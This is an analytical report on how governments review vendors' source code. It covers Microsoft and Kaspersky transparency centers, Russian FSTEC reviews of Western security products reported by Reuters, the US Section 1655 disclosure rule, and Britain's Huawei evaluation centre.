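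*Microsoft in China*, a critical report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory, argues that CNITSEC's access to Microsoft's source code probably helped Chinese hackers find at least one vulnerability, CVE-2018-0802, in the part of Office that displays equations. The hackers reportedly used this flaw about a month before a Chinese security company disclosed it, and CNITSEC had been able to read Office code since a 2007 renewal of the agreement. But the timing shows only that the hackers knew about the flaw early. Outside analysts have also wondered whether Microsoft still had the source code for the equation editor, which another company had written many years before, because Microsoft seemed to have edited the binary by hand when it repaired a similar flaw in November 2017. If Microsoft no longer had the source code, CNITSEC can't have found the flaw by reading Microsoft's code.

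In September 2016 Microsoft announced a transparency center in Beijing. Visitors could review products "both manually and by running tools", according to Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*, but could not alter what customers received. The same year, Microsoft objected to a Chinese cybersecurity bill, arguing that sharing source code cannot prove a product secure and "only proves there is source code", as Fortune (2016) reported. This argument somewhat understates the value of source code, and Microsoft made it while opening centers around the world to show its own.

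Microsoft has apparently closed its Beijing center. Horizon Advisory, citing an August 2025 Bloomberg story, reports that Microsoft confirmed shutting its transparency centers in China. By late 2016 the company had announced five centers, in Redmond, Brussels, Beijing, Singapore and Brasília, and it now counts four, which is consistent with the closure. Horizon Advisory found no public evidence that Microsoft had also cancelled the agreements that let Chinese agencies review its code.

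American officials may not know either. In 2018 Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote a law requiring defense contractors to disclose when certain countries, including China, had asked for their source code. In a 2025 letter, she questioned whether the Pentagon was properly enforcing such laws. MeriTalk reports that she also asked whether Microsoft had told the department about any duty to share code under Chinese law.

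### Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative

Unlike Microsoft, which opened its code to win customers, Kaspersky was trying to keep the ones it had. In 2017 the United States barred federal agencies from using the Russian company's antivirus software because of the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence. That October Kaspersky announced what became its Global Transparency Initiative. It promised that an "internationally recognized authority" would review its source code in early 2018, and that it would open three transparency centers, in the United States, Europe and Asia, by 2020 (Meyer (2017), in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again*).

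Antivirus software can send suspicious files from a customer's computer to the vendor for analysis, and Kaspersky's customers worried about who in Russia might see them. As part of the initiative, Kaspersky began processing European users' files in Zurich in November 2018. By the end of 2020 it had done the same for the United States, Canada and much of Asia and the Pacific, and it later added Latin America and the Middle East.

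Kaspersky said less about two other promises. It had planned to relocate the assembly of its software, the step that turns source code into the product, and to have an independent party oversee it. Its later announcements report that the data has moved, but they don't mention the assembly or include a result from the independent source-code review. They do report an accounting firm's audits of how Kaspersky protects its virus-detection rules from unauthorized changes. These audits are useful, but an auditor can approve such protections without reading the software's source code.

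Kaspersky now has 13 centers: four in western Europe (Zurich, Madrid, Rome and Utrecht), four in East and Southeast Asia (Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur), two in Latin America (São Paulo and Bogotá), and one each in Istanbul, Riyadh and Kigali. It closed its center in Woburn, Massachusetts, and no longer has one in the United States, where suspicion of the company prompted the initiative.

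Kaspersky offers visitors three levels of review, named after ski slopes. The easiest, the "blue piste", is a briefing on how the company develops software and handles data, and is also available remotely. At the harder levels, visitors read source code, and the hardest is a thorough review of the most critical parts. Since July 2023 Kaspersky has offered the code of all products that customers run on their own premises. Before then, it showed only the code of its main products. Visitors may also inspect virus-detection rules and past updates.

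They can also check build equivalence by rebuilding a product with the help of Kaspersky's experts and comparing it with the public release. This check can't reveal a backdoor in the source code, because both copies would contain it and still match. Someone would have to find it by reading the code. Kazakova, one of the company's public affairs managers, is therefore wrong to maintain in *Global Transparency Initiative as a framework for increasing trust in cyberspace* that the procedure ensures the source code has no hidden functions.

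Kaspersky admits government cybersecurity agencies and business customers, but refuses any intelligence or law enforcement agency with the mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations. This rule is a sensible response to the risk that a reviewer will find a vulnerability and keep it secret, but it is hard to apply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which carries out offensive operations, so a strict reading would exclude the agency a British ministry would ask for advice. An intelligence service could also send an organization that presents itself as a certification body, as CNITSEC did.

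### The programs compared

Cisco's service, which it introduced in 2015, is a useful third case because the company published fairly detailed rules for visitors.

| | Microsoft | Kaspersky | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Agencies of governments and international organizations that Microsoft considers qualified | Government cybersecurity agencies and business customers; no agencies with offensive cyber roles | Any customer that pays and accepts the rules |
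| What they see | Selected source code, online or at a center; technical documents | Source code, virus-detection rules, updates and development documents | Source code, at a Cisco facility |
| Which tools they may bring | Their own, at least in Singapore | No published rule | Their own analysis software, which later terms required them to leave behind; no electronic devices |
| Whether they can build the binary | Forbidden in 2003; current public terms don't mention it | Yes, with help from Kaspersky's staff | Unclear |
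| What they may take away or publish | No disclosure of code under the 2003 terms; Russian agencies could share conclusions within the state from 2010 | No published rule on notes or findings; access is for "consultation purposes only" | No software or printouts; visitors must report vulnerabilities to Cisco |

Kaspersky gives visitors the best way to check that they have seen the right code, and it also had the most distrust to overcome. Cisco's rule that visitors must report vulnerabilities is the most useful one for other customers, provided visitors obey it.

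Few security companies offer anything similar. A 2025 study of 14 vendors found that only three gave customers access to transparency centers, according to Kaspersky (2026), one of the three. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria commissioned the study, and the antivirus testing company AV-Comparatives, the business school MCI and the law firm Studio Legale Tremolada carried it out. Kaspersky met or exceeded industry benchmarks in 57 of 60 categories, the best result of any vendor, and has publicized this heavily. But the study mostly scored vendors on what they make available, and a company that few governments distrust has less reason to build a transparency center.

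### How much code visitors read

Kaspersky's pages on its transparency initiative don't include the number of visits to its transparency centers, how many visitors asked to see source code, or what they found. The company does publish other figures. It reported 64 requests from governments and law enforcement agencies in the first half of 2026, all but one for technical information that did not concern individuals. By 2020, it had fixed 76 bugs reported by outside researchers and had paid them a total of $57,750.

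The information the company has disclosed suggests that serious code review was uncommon. It said visitors had requested the blue-piste briefing more than any other option since 2018, and it offered only that briefing at its Rome and Utrecht centers when they opened. Kazakova wrote in about 2020 that only a small percentage of visitors had the technical background to benefit from everything on offer. Kaspersky responded with a training program on how to assess a product's security. Governments may have wanted the right to inspect the code more than the inspection itself, or they may have lacked the staff to do it.

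Microsoft's figures have a similar limitation, because they count the agencies that have joined, whether those agencies log in every day or never. Even a diligent agency could read only a small part of Windows on a visit. If ten engineers spent two 40-hour weeks at a center and each read 1,000 lines an hour, which is far too fast for careful work, they would cover 800,000 lines. That is about 2% of Windows XP, which is commonly estimated at around 40 million lines. Search functions, analysis tools and previous study online would help them choose which 2% to read, but the terms don't show how well any agency chose.

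Neither company's program pages mention any vulnerability or backdoor that a visiting government found, though a government may keep such a finding to itself.

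## What reporting revealed about Russian reviews of Western software

Microsoft announced its Russian agreement at a launch event. Other Western vendors let Russian laboratories read their code without announcing it, and in many cases did not tell the American agencies that ran the same software. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from a Reuters investigation in 2017 and 2018.

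### How the reporters worked

Reporters learned which Western products had gone through a source-code review mainly from approval records published by FSTEC, the Russian defense agency that certifies firewalls and similar products. *Under pressure, Western tech firms bow to Russian demands to share cyber* (Schectman, Volz and Stubbs, 2017) combined these records with company statements and interviews with eight current and former US officials, four company executives and three US trade lawyers. The October follow-up, Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), covered a single product, ArcSight. A third story, Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018), compared the Russian records with hundreds of US procurement documents to see which American agencies used software that Russia had reviewed.

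The records are good evidence that a review took place, but not of what the engineers read or found. On Russia's motives, the reporters had to rely mostly on Americans who already distrusted the Russian agencies.

From 1996 to 2013, FSTEC reviewed source code as part of its approvals for 13 Western products, fewer than one a year. In the three years before June 2017 it carried out 28 reviews, more than nine a year. The reporters' sources said the growth in Russian requests began when relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That is plausible, but Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance also gave Russia a new reason to look for backdoors, and vendors may have applied for more certificates. The figures cover only FSTEC. The FSB was also making requests, so the total is presumably higher.

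### Which vendors took part, and where

The three stories name six vendors that let Russia review their code. Cisco would not discuss Russia, so its row in the table describes its general practice with regulators.

| Vendor | Product and year of review | Laboratory | Place | Controls, according to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not named | Information Security Center, based outside Moscow | Facilities that IBM controls | "Strict procedures" |
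| Cisco | Not named | Not named | "Trusted" independent laboratories | Regulators see small parts of the code, which Cisco first checks for vulnerabilities |
| SAP | HANA, a database system, 2016 | Not named | An SAP facility in Germany | No recording devices or pencils |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | ArcSight, 2016 | Echelon | An HPE research center outside Russia | Close supervision; no code leaves the premises |
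| McAfee | Security monitoring software, 2015 | Echelon | McAfee premises in the United States | Supervision; reviewers cannot remove or alter code |
| Symantec | Endpoint Protection, an antivirus program, 2012 | Not named | A secure facility, location not given | Supervision; reviewers cannot remove or alter code |

The three vendors whose locations are known all kept the code outside Russia and made the reviewers come to it. Most of the controls were meant to prevent copying. Cisco's advance check is the only one in the table aimed at vulnerabilities. It is sensible, but it removes only the flaws Cisco can find itself, and the dangerous flaws are the ones a reviewer notices after Cisco has missed them.

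### Echelon's two roles

Echelon is a private Moscow company and one of several accredited laboratories that vendors could hire. On its website, it described itself as an official laboratory of the FSB, FSTEC and the defense ministry. It also displayed medals there that the ministry had awarded it in 2013 for "protection of state secrets", and sometimes referred to its president, Alexey Markov, as the head of the ministry's "Attestation Center". IBM's reviewer started under an institute of the same ministry.

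Markov told Schectman and colleagues that Echelon was independent, though it did business with the military and law enforcement. He said the title only reflected its role as an outside tester of military technology, and the medals were generic and insignificant. His answer about the military ties is reasonable, because any laboratory that tests military software will have dealings with the military. A foreign vendor has more reason to worry about what the laboratory must do when it finds a flaw.

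Markov told Reuters that he had to report any vulnerability to the Russian government, but did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform the developer immediately, before they send a report to a government database of security threats. The part of its statement that Reuters published does not mention permission. A duty to report is hard to reconcile with a need for permission, and neither Markov nor FSTEC explained what happens if the developer refuses. Even if the developer is always told first, the state has a description of a flaw that can be exploited until the developer writes a fix and customers install it.

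In a 2014 paper, Echelon's directors reported finding vulnerabilities in half of the software they reviewed, Russian and foreign combined. If that rate held for FSTEC's 28 reviews, about 14 of them found vulnerabilities. Markov thought such discoveries were good for everyone, since the laboratory proves its skill and the developer gets to fix a mistake. He has a point, because if Echelon reported a flaw and the vendor repaired it, the vendor's American customers became safer too.

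### Symantec's refusal

Symantec decided in 2016 to stop using outside testers that have ties to a foreign state or get most of their revenue from security testing that governments require. Echelon did not meet this standard. Symantec's chief executive later said that the company had halted source-code reviews by all governments that year, not only Russia's.

The rule about revenue is the more interesting of the two, because a laboratory that gets most of its income from compulsory testing depends on the regulator that accredits it, whoever owns the laboratory. But if applied strictly, the rule would probably also exclude some Western laboratories whose main business is certification.

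Symantec did not believe that Russia had tried to hack into its products. Its spokeswoman, Kristen Batch, presented the refusal as a choice to protect existing customers rather than seek a larger share of the Russian market. As a result, Symantec could no longer get approval for some of its business products in Russia, a loss it did not quantify. The research company IDC expected Russians to spend $18.4 billion on information technology in 2017, but security software was only a small part of that.

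Symantec's refusal of future reviews did not undo the 2012 review of Endpoint Protection, which the Pentagon, the FBI and the Social Security Administration were still using in January 2018. Symantec said that Russia had never reviewed the newest version, from late 2016, and that the older one had received numerous updates since the review. But updates fix only flaws that the vendor knows about or happens to remove while changing something else. Symantec kept selling the older version through 2017 and planned to support it through 2019.

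Trend Micro also refused to let Russia review TippingPoint, a security product it sold to the US military. Steve Quane, one of its executives, told Reuters that it was "incredibly dangerous" to let people look at source code even for a minute. McAfee announced in 2017 that it would stop allowing government-required reviews.

### ArcSight

ArcSight is a monitoring system that collects activity records from the servers, firewalls and computers on a network. It searches them for suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds, and alerts an analyst when it finds one. The US Army, Navy and Air Force used it, and it helped guard SIPRNet, the network on which the Pentagon exchanges secret information. In April 2017 the Pentagon's logistics agency wrote that ArcSight was "so embedded" that the agency could not consider a competitor without overhauling its systems.

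HPE wanted to sell ArcSight to the Russian public sector as well, which required an FSTEC certificate. Echelon reviewed the source code in 2016, while the US government was accusing Russia of a growing number of cyberattacks on American targets.

Greg Martin, a former security architect for ArcSight, called the review "a huge security vulnerability" because it gave an adversary inside access. Allen Pomeroy, who used to help ArcSight's customers build their defenses, said an attacker could use a flaw in the code to stop the system from noticing an intrusion, leaving analysts unable to respond. Six former US intelligence officials also feared that the review could help Russia find weaknesses that attackers could use to blind the military to an attack.

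HPE pointed to its controls and said it had allowed such reviews for years. It called the reporters' questions about possible vulnerabilities "hypothetical and speculative". It also said the Russian review had discovered no "backdoor vulnerabilities", but declined to give details. Echelon may still have found ordinary flaws, as it did in half of the products it examined.

Alan Paller, the founder of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, was less alarmed because an attacker who knew of a flaw in ArcSight would still have to get past firewalls and other defenses to reach it. That is true, but ArcSight was meant to detect attackers who had already got past the firewalls, and a flaw in it would be most useful to them.

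In *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians*, Schneier correctly pointed out that any weakness the Russians found would threaten every ArcSight customer, not only the Pentagon. But he also wrote that HPE had given the Russians a copy of the code, apparently because they asked nicely. Reuters had described a supervised review in which the Russians received no copy, and HPE had agreed to it to get the certificate.

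Russia had some grounds for wanting reassurance. ArcSight's Russian users included the bank VTB and the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, and American intelligence would have had an obvious interest in a backdoor into their systems. The Pentagon had not required a source-code review before buying ArcSight, and generally did not require one for off-the-shelf software.

The Pentagon agency that ran the military's networks told Reuters that HPE had not disclosed the Russian review to it. The agency's contracts did not require vendors to disclose such reviews.

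HPE completed the sale of ArcSight to the British company Micro Focus in September 2017. After the story appeared, Micro Focus sharply restricted government reviews.

### The same products across Washington

The January 2018 story raised the same concern about at least a dozen federal agencies. At least seven agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, used ArcSight. The State Department, the Internal Revenue Service, NASA and the Army used SAP HANA to store and analyze data. McAfee's monitoring software protected networks at the Treasury and the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that guards the military's classified information.

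This overlap shows that a flaw found in a Russian review would have had valuable targets, but purchase records do not establish that those targets were exposed. An agency may not have been running the version that Russia reviewed, or an attacker may not have been able to reach it from outside.

### No known attack

The officials interviewed in June 2017 could not name a hack that a review had made possible, and neither could anyone the reporters asked about ArcSight in October. By January 2018, Reuters had still found no attack in which a review played a part.

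This is weak evidence that the reviews were safe. An investigator may learn which flaw the attackers used in a break-in, but usually not how they found it. A flaw an engineer noticed in a clean room looks the same as one a hacker found by testing the binary. The investigator would also have to know that a review had taken place, and the vendors had often told nobody in the US government.

The evidence of harm is no better. It consists of what the reviewers could have done and the FSB's reputation, and Russian hackers had many other ways to break into systems. The best-known Russian breach of US agencies since then, which came to light in December 2020, did not require anyone to show the hackers source code. They broke into the systems of the software company SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in its updates.

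No public report since 2018 appears to have tied an attack to one of the Russian reviews. A better test would compare products that FSTEC reviewed with similar products that it did not. It would be suspicious if Russian hackers had used vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor much more often in the reviewed products. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it might be inconclusive with only a few dozen reviewed products.

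### The American response

US officials told reporters in 2017 that they had warned companies about the reviews. The officials could stop a review only if the technology had restricted military uses or the review violated sanctions.

In December 2016 President Obama barred dealings with the FSB over Russia's alleged interference in the presidential election. Because the FSB approves imports of encryption products, the ban threatened ordinary sales, and American technology companies quietly lobbied to soften it, according to Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban on Working With* (2017). In February 2017 the Treasury allowed companies to keep applying to the FSB for import permits and certifications.

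The White House disliked the reviews but let vendors decide whether to comply. One official told Schectman and colleagues that complying was "a private business decision". After the ArcSight story, Reuters' *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017) reported that Rob Joyce, the White House coordinator who called such demands protectionist, was more concerned about foreign competitors copying American products than about security.

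Senator Jeanne Shaheen questioned the Pentagon about ArcSight, and in December 2017 the Pentagon replied that Russian and Chinese reviews might help those countries discover vulnerabilities. It was already exploring whether to make vendors disclose such reviews. Congress then enacted Shaheen's disclosure requirement as Section 1655 of the 2019 defense authorization act. The Senate passed the final bill by 87 votes to 10, according to VOA's *Congress Passes Bill Forcing Tech Companies To Disclose Foreign Software Probes*, and President Trump signed it in August 2018.

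Section 1655 bars the Pentagon from using information technology, security products or weapon systems from a vendor that has not made certain disclosures, though it does not forbid the vendor to show its code to Russia. The vendor must say whether any foreign government has reviewed code written specially for the Pentagon. For other products the Pentagon uses, it must say whether a government on an official list of cyber threats has reviewed the source code. It must also disclose certain export licences. If the defense secretary sees a risk, the department can attach conditions to the purchase. Shaheen's staff gave the example of keeping the software out of classified settings, according to NDTV's *US Bill Would Force Tech Companies to Disclose Foreign Software Probes*.

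The duty covers only reviews since August 2013. These include those of ArcSight, SAP HANA and McAfee's software, but not the 2012 review of Symantec's software or most of the reviews FSTEC carried out in its first 18 years of examining Western code.

The act also created a database of reviewed software that other agencies could search and the public could ask to see. This would have reduced some of the secrecy that the reporters had to work around. The Software Alliance, an industry group, worried that such legislation could force companies to choose between American and foreign customers. In *NDAA Source Code Review Program (Sections 1654–1655)* (2018), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Pentagon that several companies were negotiating foreign deals and needed to know what the rules would be.

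The Pentagon took six years to publish a draft rule. The proposal, in Federal Register (2024), would require vendors to enter their disclosures in a department database before they could win a contract, and to keep them up to date afterwards. It would cover off-the-shelf products and even the smallest purchases, but exempt open-source software.

The draft would require considerably more disclosure than the law does, as Steptoe noted. Its clauses replace the list of threatening governments with any "foreign person or foreign government", so a vendor would have to report a German customer's visit to its transparency center just as it would a review for FSTEC. Read literally, the clause might even cover a foreign programmer on the vendor's own staff. These extra reports would make the Russian and Chinese reviews harder to pick out. The Pentagon expected about 12,400 bidders a year to file disclosures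 and estimated half an hour per response, which seems far too little for a large company that has to check more than a decade of access by foreigners.

Comments on the draft rule closed in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed by late 2026. The Pentagon has meanwhile been overhauling its purchasing rules. Its July memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), cites a presidential order that federal purchasing rules should contain only what a statute requires or sound procurement needs. The basic duty to disclose should meet that standard, because Congress enacted it, but the draft's extension to every foreign person is harder to defend. Even a final rule on source code might not last, since the same memo suspended the next phase of a separate program for checking contractors' own cybersecurity less than a year after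 the rule behind it took effect.

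## What a decade of supervised review of Huawei's code found

Britain has published more about its reviews of a foreign vendor's code than any other country. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff read the source code of the Huawei equipment that British phone and broadband companies use, and an Oversight Board published yearly reports from 2015 to 2021. The reports describe hundreds of vulnerabilities but no backdoor. They also describe an almost ten-year struggle to establish whether the code the staff read was the code running on the equipment.

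### Who runs the center

Huawei owns and funds the center, as Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* noted, but the British state directs its work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, approves the yearly program, leads the appointment of senior staff and sponsors everyone's security clearance, which is the same level the intelligence services require for their own members. Three people who had already started work failed clearance in 2017 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

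The British reviewers have far more control than visitors to a vendor's transparency center. They work on site all year and develop their own tools, and the NCSC decides which products they examine. Huawei's headquarters is supposed to supply source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. In return, the code stays in a building that Huawei's security team has approved.

A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government set up the Oversight Board the following year. The head of the NCSC chairs it, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The other members come from Huawei, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. GCHQ decides disputes, but the members agreed unanimously on each report from 2018 to 2021. Some of the reports' criticism is harsh, and it is more believable because Huawei's executives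 agreed to publish it.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young also checks every year whether the center can operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. It has mostly found small problems. In 2020, for example, the hardware for six of nine requests arrived late, though the Board thought this had done no harm.

### What about 40 people could cover

| Report | Year covered | Staff at year's end | Product evaluations | Build equivalence shown | Conclusion |
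|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | Not stated | 27 | One product | "Only limited assurance" that risks had been mitigated |
| 2019 | 2018 | 38 | 39 | One product, three more under test | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | 2019 | 39 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 39 | 24 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality; better assurance expected under a new law |

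In 2019 the center completed about one product evaluation per staff member, and four studies of how Huawei products worked together in an operator's network. The pandemic reduced the number in 2020. The NCSC wanted the staff to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and Huawei made this harder by supplying different versions of the same product. Four British operators were running five versions of its 5G base station in 2019, and the center had to analyze each one. Huawei maintained that all five belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the center couldn't rely on reviews in other countries.

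The reports give no total cost. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) said only that the 2018 budget was 160% of the previous year's, partly because the center was moving to a larger building.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the Board offered only limited assurance, and from 2019 this covered whether anyone could manage the risks in the long term. The Board insisted that British networks were no more vulnerable than before and that, if anything, operators could protect them better because they knew more about the flaws.

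### Several hundred vulnerabilities

The center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The Board did not publish a list or an exact count. Many of the flaws were both serious and basic, such as default passwords, weak encryption, programs that stopped working when they received malformed messages, and missing length checks like the one in the firewall example.

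The NCSC attributed the 2019 rise in flaws found to the center's growing skill and to a few badly written components, rather than to worse products. Such counts can mislead because a better reviewer finds more flaws in the same code.

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2019 report, which compared two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The software included OpenSSL, a widely used free library of encryption code. A careful vendor keeps one current copy of such a library in a product, so that it has to fix any flaw in only one place. The older version of Huawei's software contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies of 14 versions.

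The newer software was much tidier, with six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones. But it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. An attacker could look these up without seeing Huawei's source code.

Since 2013 Huawei had required its programmers to copy data with safe functions, which check that the data will fit. The center examined the binary on a circuit board that handles traffic from outside the network. About 11% of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions, and 22% of those to a family that copies text, went to unsafe versions. The center found part of the reason in the source code, where programmers had in places redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. Someone reading the code would see the approved name and might well miss the problem. The Board suspected that some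 developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The center needed both the binary and the source code to understand this problem, which is a good reason to give reviewers both.

Some problems were slow to fix. Many Huawei circuit boards ran an old third-party operating system whose mainstream support was due to end in 2020. All programs on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019. A year later, a quarter still needed work, partly because engineers often had to visit the equipment in person.

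In 2018, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it writes software. The NCSC was skeptical because a similar promise in 2012 had produced no visible improvement. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the center reported in 2020, yet the center's work showed "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products. The review got individual flaws repaired but had much less influence on how Huawei wrote later products.

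### Proving build equivalence

The results from Banbury applied to British networks only if operators were running binaries built from the source code reviewed there. The British reports refer to proof of this as "binary equivalence".

Two people can compile the same source code and get different binaries because they use different compiler versions or optimization settings, or because some tools write the date or a folder name into the result. Huawei's build process had worse problems. The computers that assembled its products often contained files left over from earlier builds, and some of its tools were long out of support and could produce different results from one run to the next.

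A mismatch between the reviewed code and the product can matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose an engineer reads a firewall's source code and sees that it checks the length of each message. If the vendor's build computer still has an old file without the check and uses that one, the firewall on sale is vulnerable even though the reviewed code is not.

To prove build equivalence, the center needs the complete source code and a copy of the vendor's build environment, meaning the same compiler, settings and supporting files. It then builds the product itself and compares the result with the vendor's official release. The two binaries may differ, but someone must be able to explain every difference, such as a build date. The center also has to check that operators have installed that release, and repeat the whole process for the next release. Kaspersky's visitors can make a similar comparison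 with help from its staff.

Even if the comparison fails, a flaw that reviewers found in the source code is probably in the product too, and they can often confirm it by testing the binary. But finding no flaws is very weak evidence that the product is secure, because it may contain code they never saw.

The center first tried to show equivalence in 2011 but failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not promise the full code and build environments until December 2016, and it finished resending the code in late 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The center had therefore worked from incomplete source code for about six years, while the Board told the government that the risks were under control.

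By the 2018 report, the center could rebuild one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but by early 2019 no British operator had been able to install the rebuilt version because it depended on other software versions that operators' networks did not have. The Board had expected the center to be able to rebuild all the other products by mid-2020, but work on three of them exposed so many faults in Huawei's build process that the Board doubted whether the effort was worth continuing. The NCSC and the center wanted Huawei to redesign the process from scratch instead.

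The center had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The 2021 report also gives a figure of eight for 2020 but doesn't make clear whether these were new builds. Huawei committed to provide equivalence for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The public record ends there, so outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei kept this commitment.

The Board described this kind of traceability as a normal by-product of modern software engineering, which seems to overestimate the rest of the industry. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, started a project in 2013 to make all of its software reproducible and were still working on it years later. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, thought the center was finding "plenty of typical industry-wide security issues". Gilmore, an American programmer and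 civil-liberties campaigner, may have been too lenient on Huawei, given the 70 copies of OpenSSL. But the Banbury center didn't examine Ericsson or Nokia, so we can't tell from the reports how much worse Huawei was than its competitors.

### Poor engineering rather than sabotage

In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed a lack of basic engineering competence. The reports don't explain its reasoning, but the flaws they describe support its conclusion. The same careless habits appeared across many products, and someone building a secret way into a base station would have little use for 304 partial copies of OpenSSL.

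The 2019 report did not establish that Huawei's equipment was free of backdoors, although Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said it had confirmed this (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had given its opinion only of the defects that the center found, and the report explained that nobody could be sure the center was reading the same code that ran in British networks. The code also contained many ordinary errors, among which a deliberate backdoor could have been hidden.

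Whether the flaws came from sabotage or carelessness may not matter much to an operator. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities if they knew about them and could reach the equipment, and that in some cases they could stop part of a network from working. A government would not need Huawei's help to do this. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had used this set of flaws in Britain.

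### Who hears about a flaw first

Gilmore described the center's staff as "classified spooks with full access to Huawei source code". Jones suspects that the center also collects flaws for GCHQ, which is reasonable because Huawei equipment is used worldwide.

Under its published rule, the center has since 2012 reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes an exception. If a vulnerability is of "national significance", the center may delay giving Huawei the full details, as it did in 2019, so that Britain can assess the danger and protect itself.

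The Board did not name the flaw, but it was probably one of the critical vulnerabilities that the center found that year in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment, in code that customers' connections could reach. The NCSC thought the code was so poor that it told Huawei to rewrite it, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" in the meantime. Huawei fixed the flaws on time but added a command in the process that could switch off other protections.

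A delay like this has a good defensive purpose. If Huawei had released a patch immediately, attackers could have compared the old and new binaries, found the flaw and used it against operators who had not yet installed the patch. Officials may also have worried about whom Huawei would tell. But the delay also let British operators protect themselves while Huawei's customers in other countries remained exposed without knowing it. The report doesn't give a maximum length for such a delay or identify who approves it.

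GCHQ also has a general procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability, which it described publicly in 2018. It normally discloses, but it can keep a flaw secret if it judges that the intelligence value outweighs the risk. The Board's reports don't explain how this procedure applies to flaws found at Banbury.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Ernst & Young checks for interference by Huawei, not by GCHQ. Its auditors found three cases in 2019 in which Huawei received a report about low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. They published no test of whether every flaw eventually reached Huawei. The Board's terms of reference also exclude the center's research into tools and techniques, which GCHQ assesses and directs. Those tools could be useful for attack as well as defense.

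Still, GCHQ could not easily have used the center's ordinary reports as a secret supply of flaws, because the operators also receive them and dozens of staff know what they contain. A secret arrangement would more likely involve a few flaws that never entered a report. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement, but the published rules would not reveal one.

Telling Huawei about vulnerabilities has become riskier for Britain since then. A Chinese rule of September 2021 requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the state, and it presumably covers those Huawei learns about from Banbury in products it also sells in China. If so, the British review now gives the Chinese state information about new vulnerabilities in equipment that British operators use.

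### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply 5G equipment, but barred it from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Ministers already had two years of reports offering only limited assurance. They treated the center's continued work as a condition for using Huawei and considered the remaining risk manageable.

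That May the United States tightened its sanctions by restricting factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs. On July 14 the British government reversed its decision. It barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after December 31, as IT World Canada reported, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The NCSC said the sanctions would affect its own and the center's ability to provide enough assurance about some products. Huawei would have to replace American-designed parts, and the center's staff would have to start again on unfamiliar hardware. The staff had begun to see this in late 2019, when Huawei was modifying products because of earlier sanctions. The Board warned that the extra work might limit how many products the center could examine, and therefore how many Britain could use.

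The sanctions were the immediate cause of the reversal. Nothing the center is known to have found between January and July would explain it, and the Oversight Board had no input into the decisions that year. But the review findings probably made Huawei's position harder to defend, and a vendor with a better record might have received more time. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because it understood the defects in the existing equipment, and it had little reason to trust Huawei to redesign its products well.

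Politics also mattered. The United States had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over the issue in March. The technical explanation is convincing, but it also suited a government that needed a reason to change its policy.

American sanctions had meanwhile made the review harder. The center was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the American trade blacklist too, which delayed some of its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the center into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owns indirectly.

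### No published report since 2021

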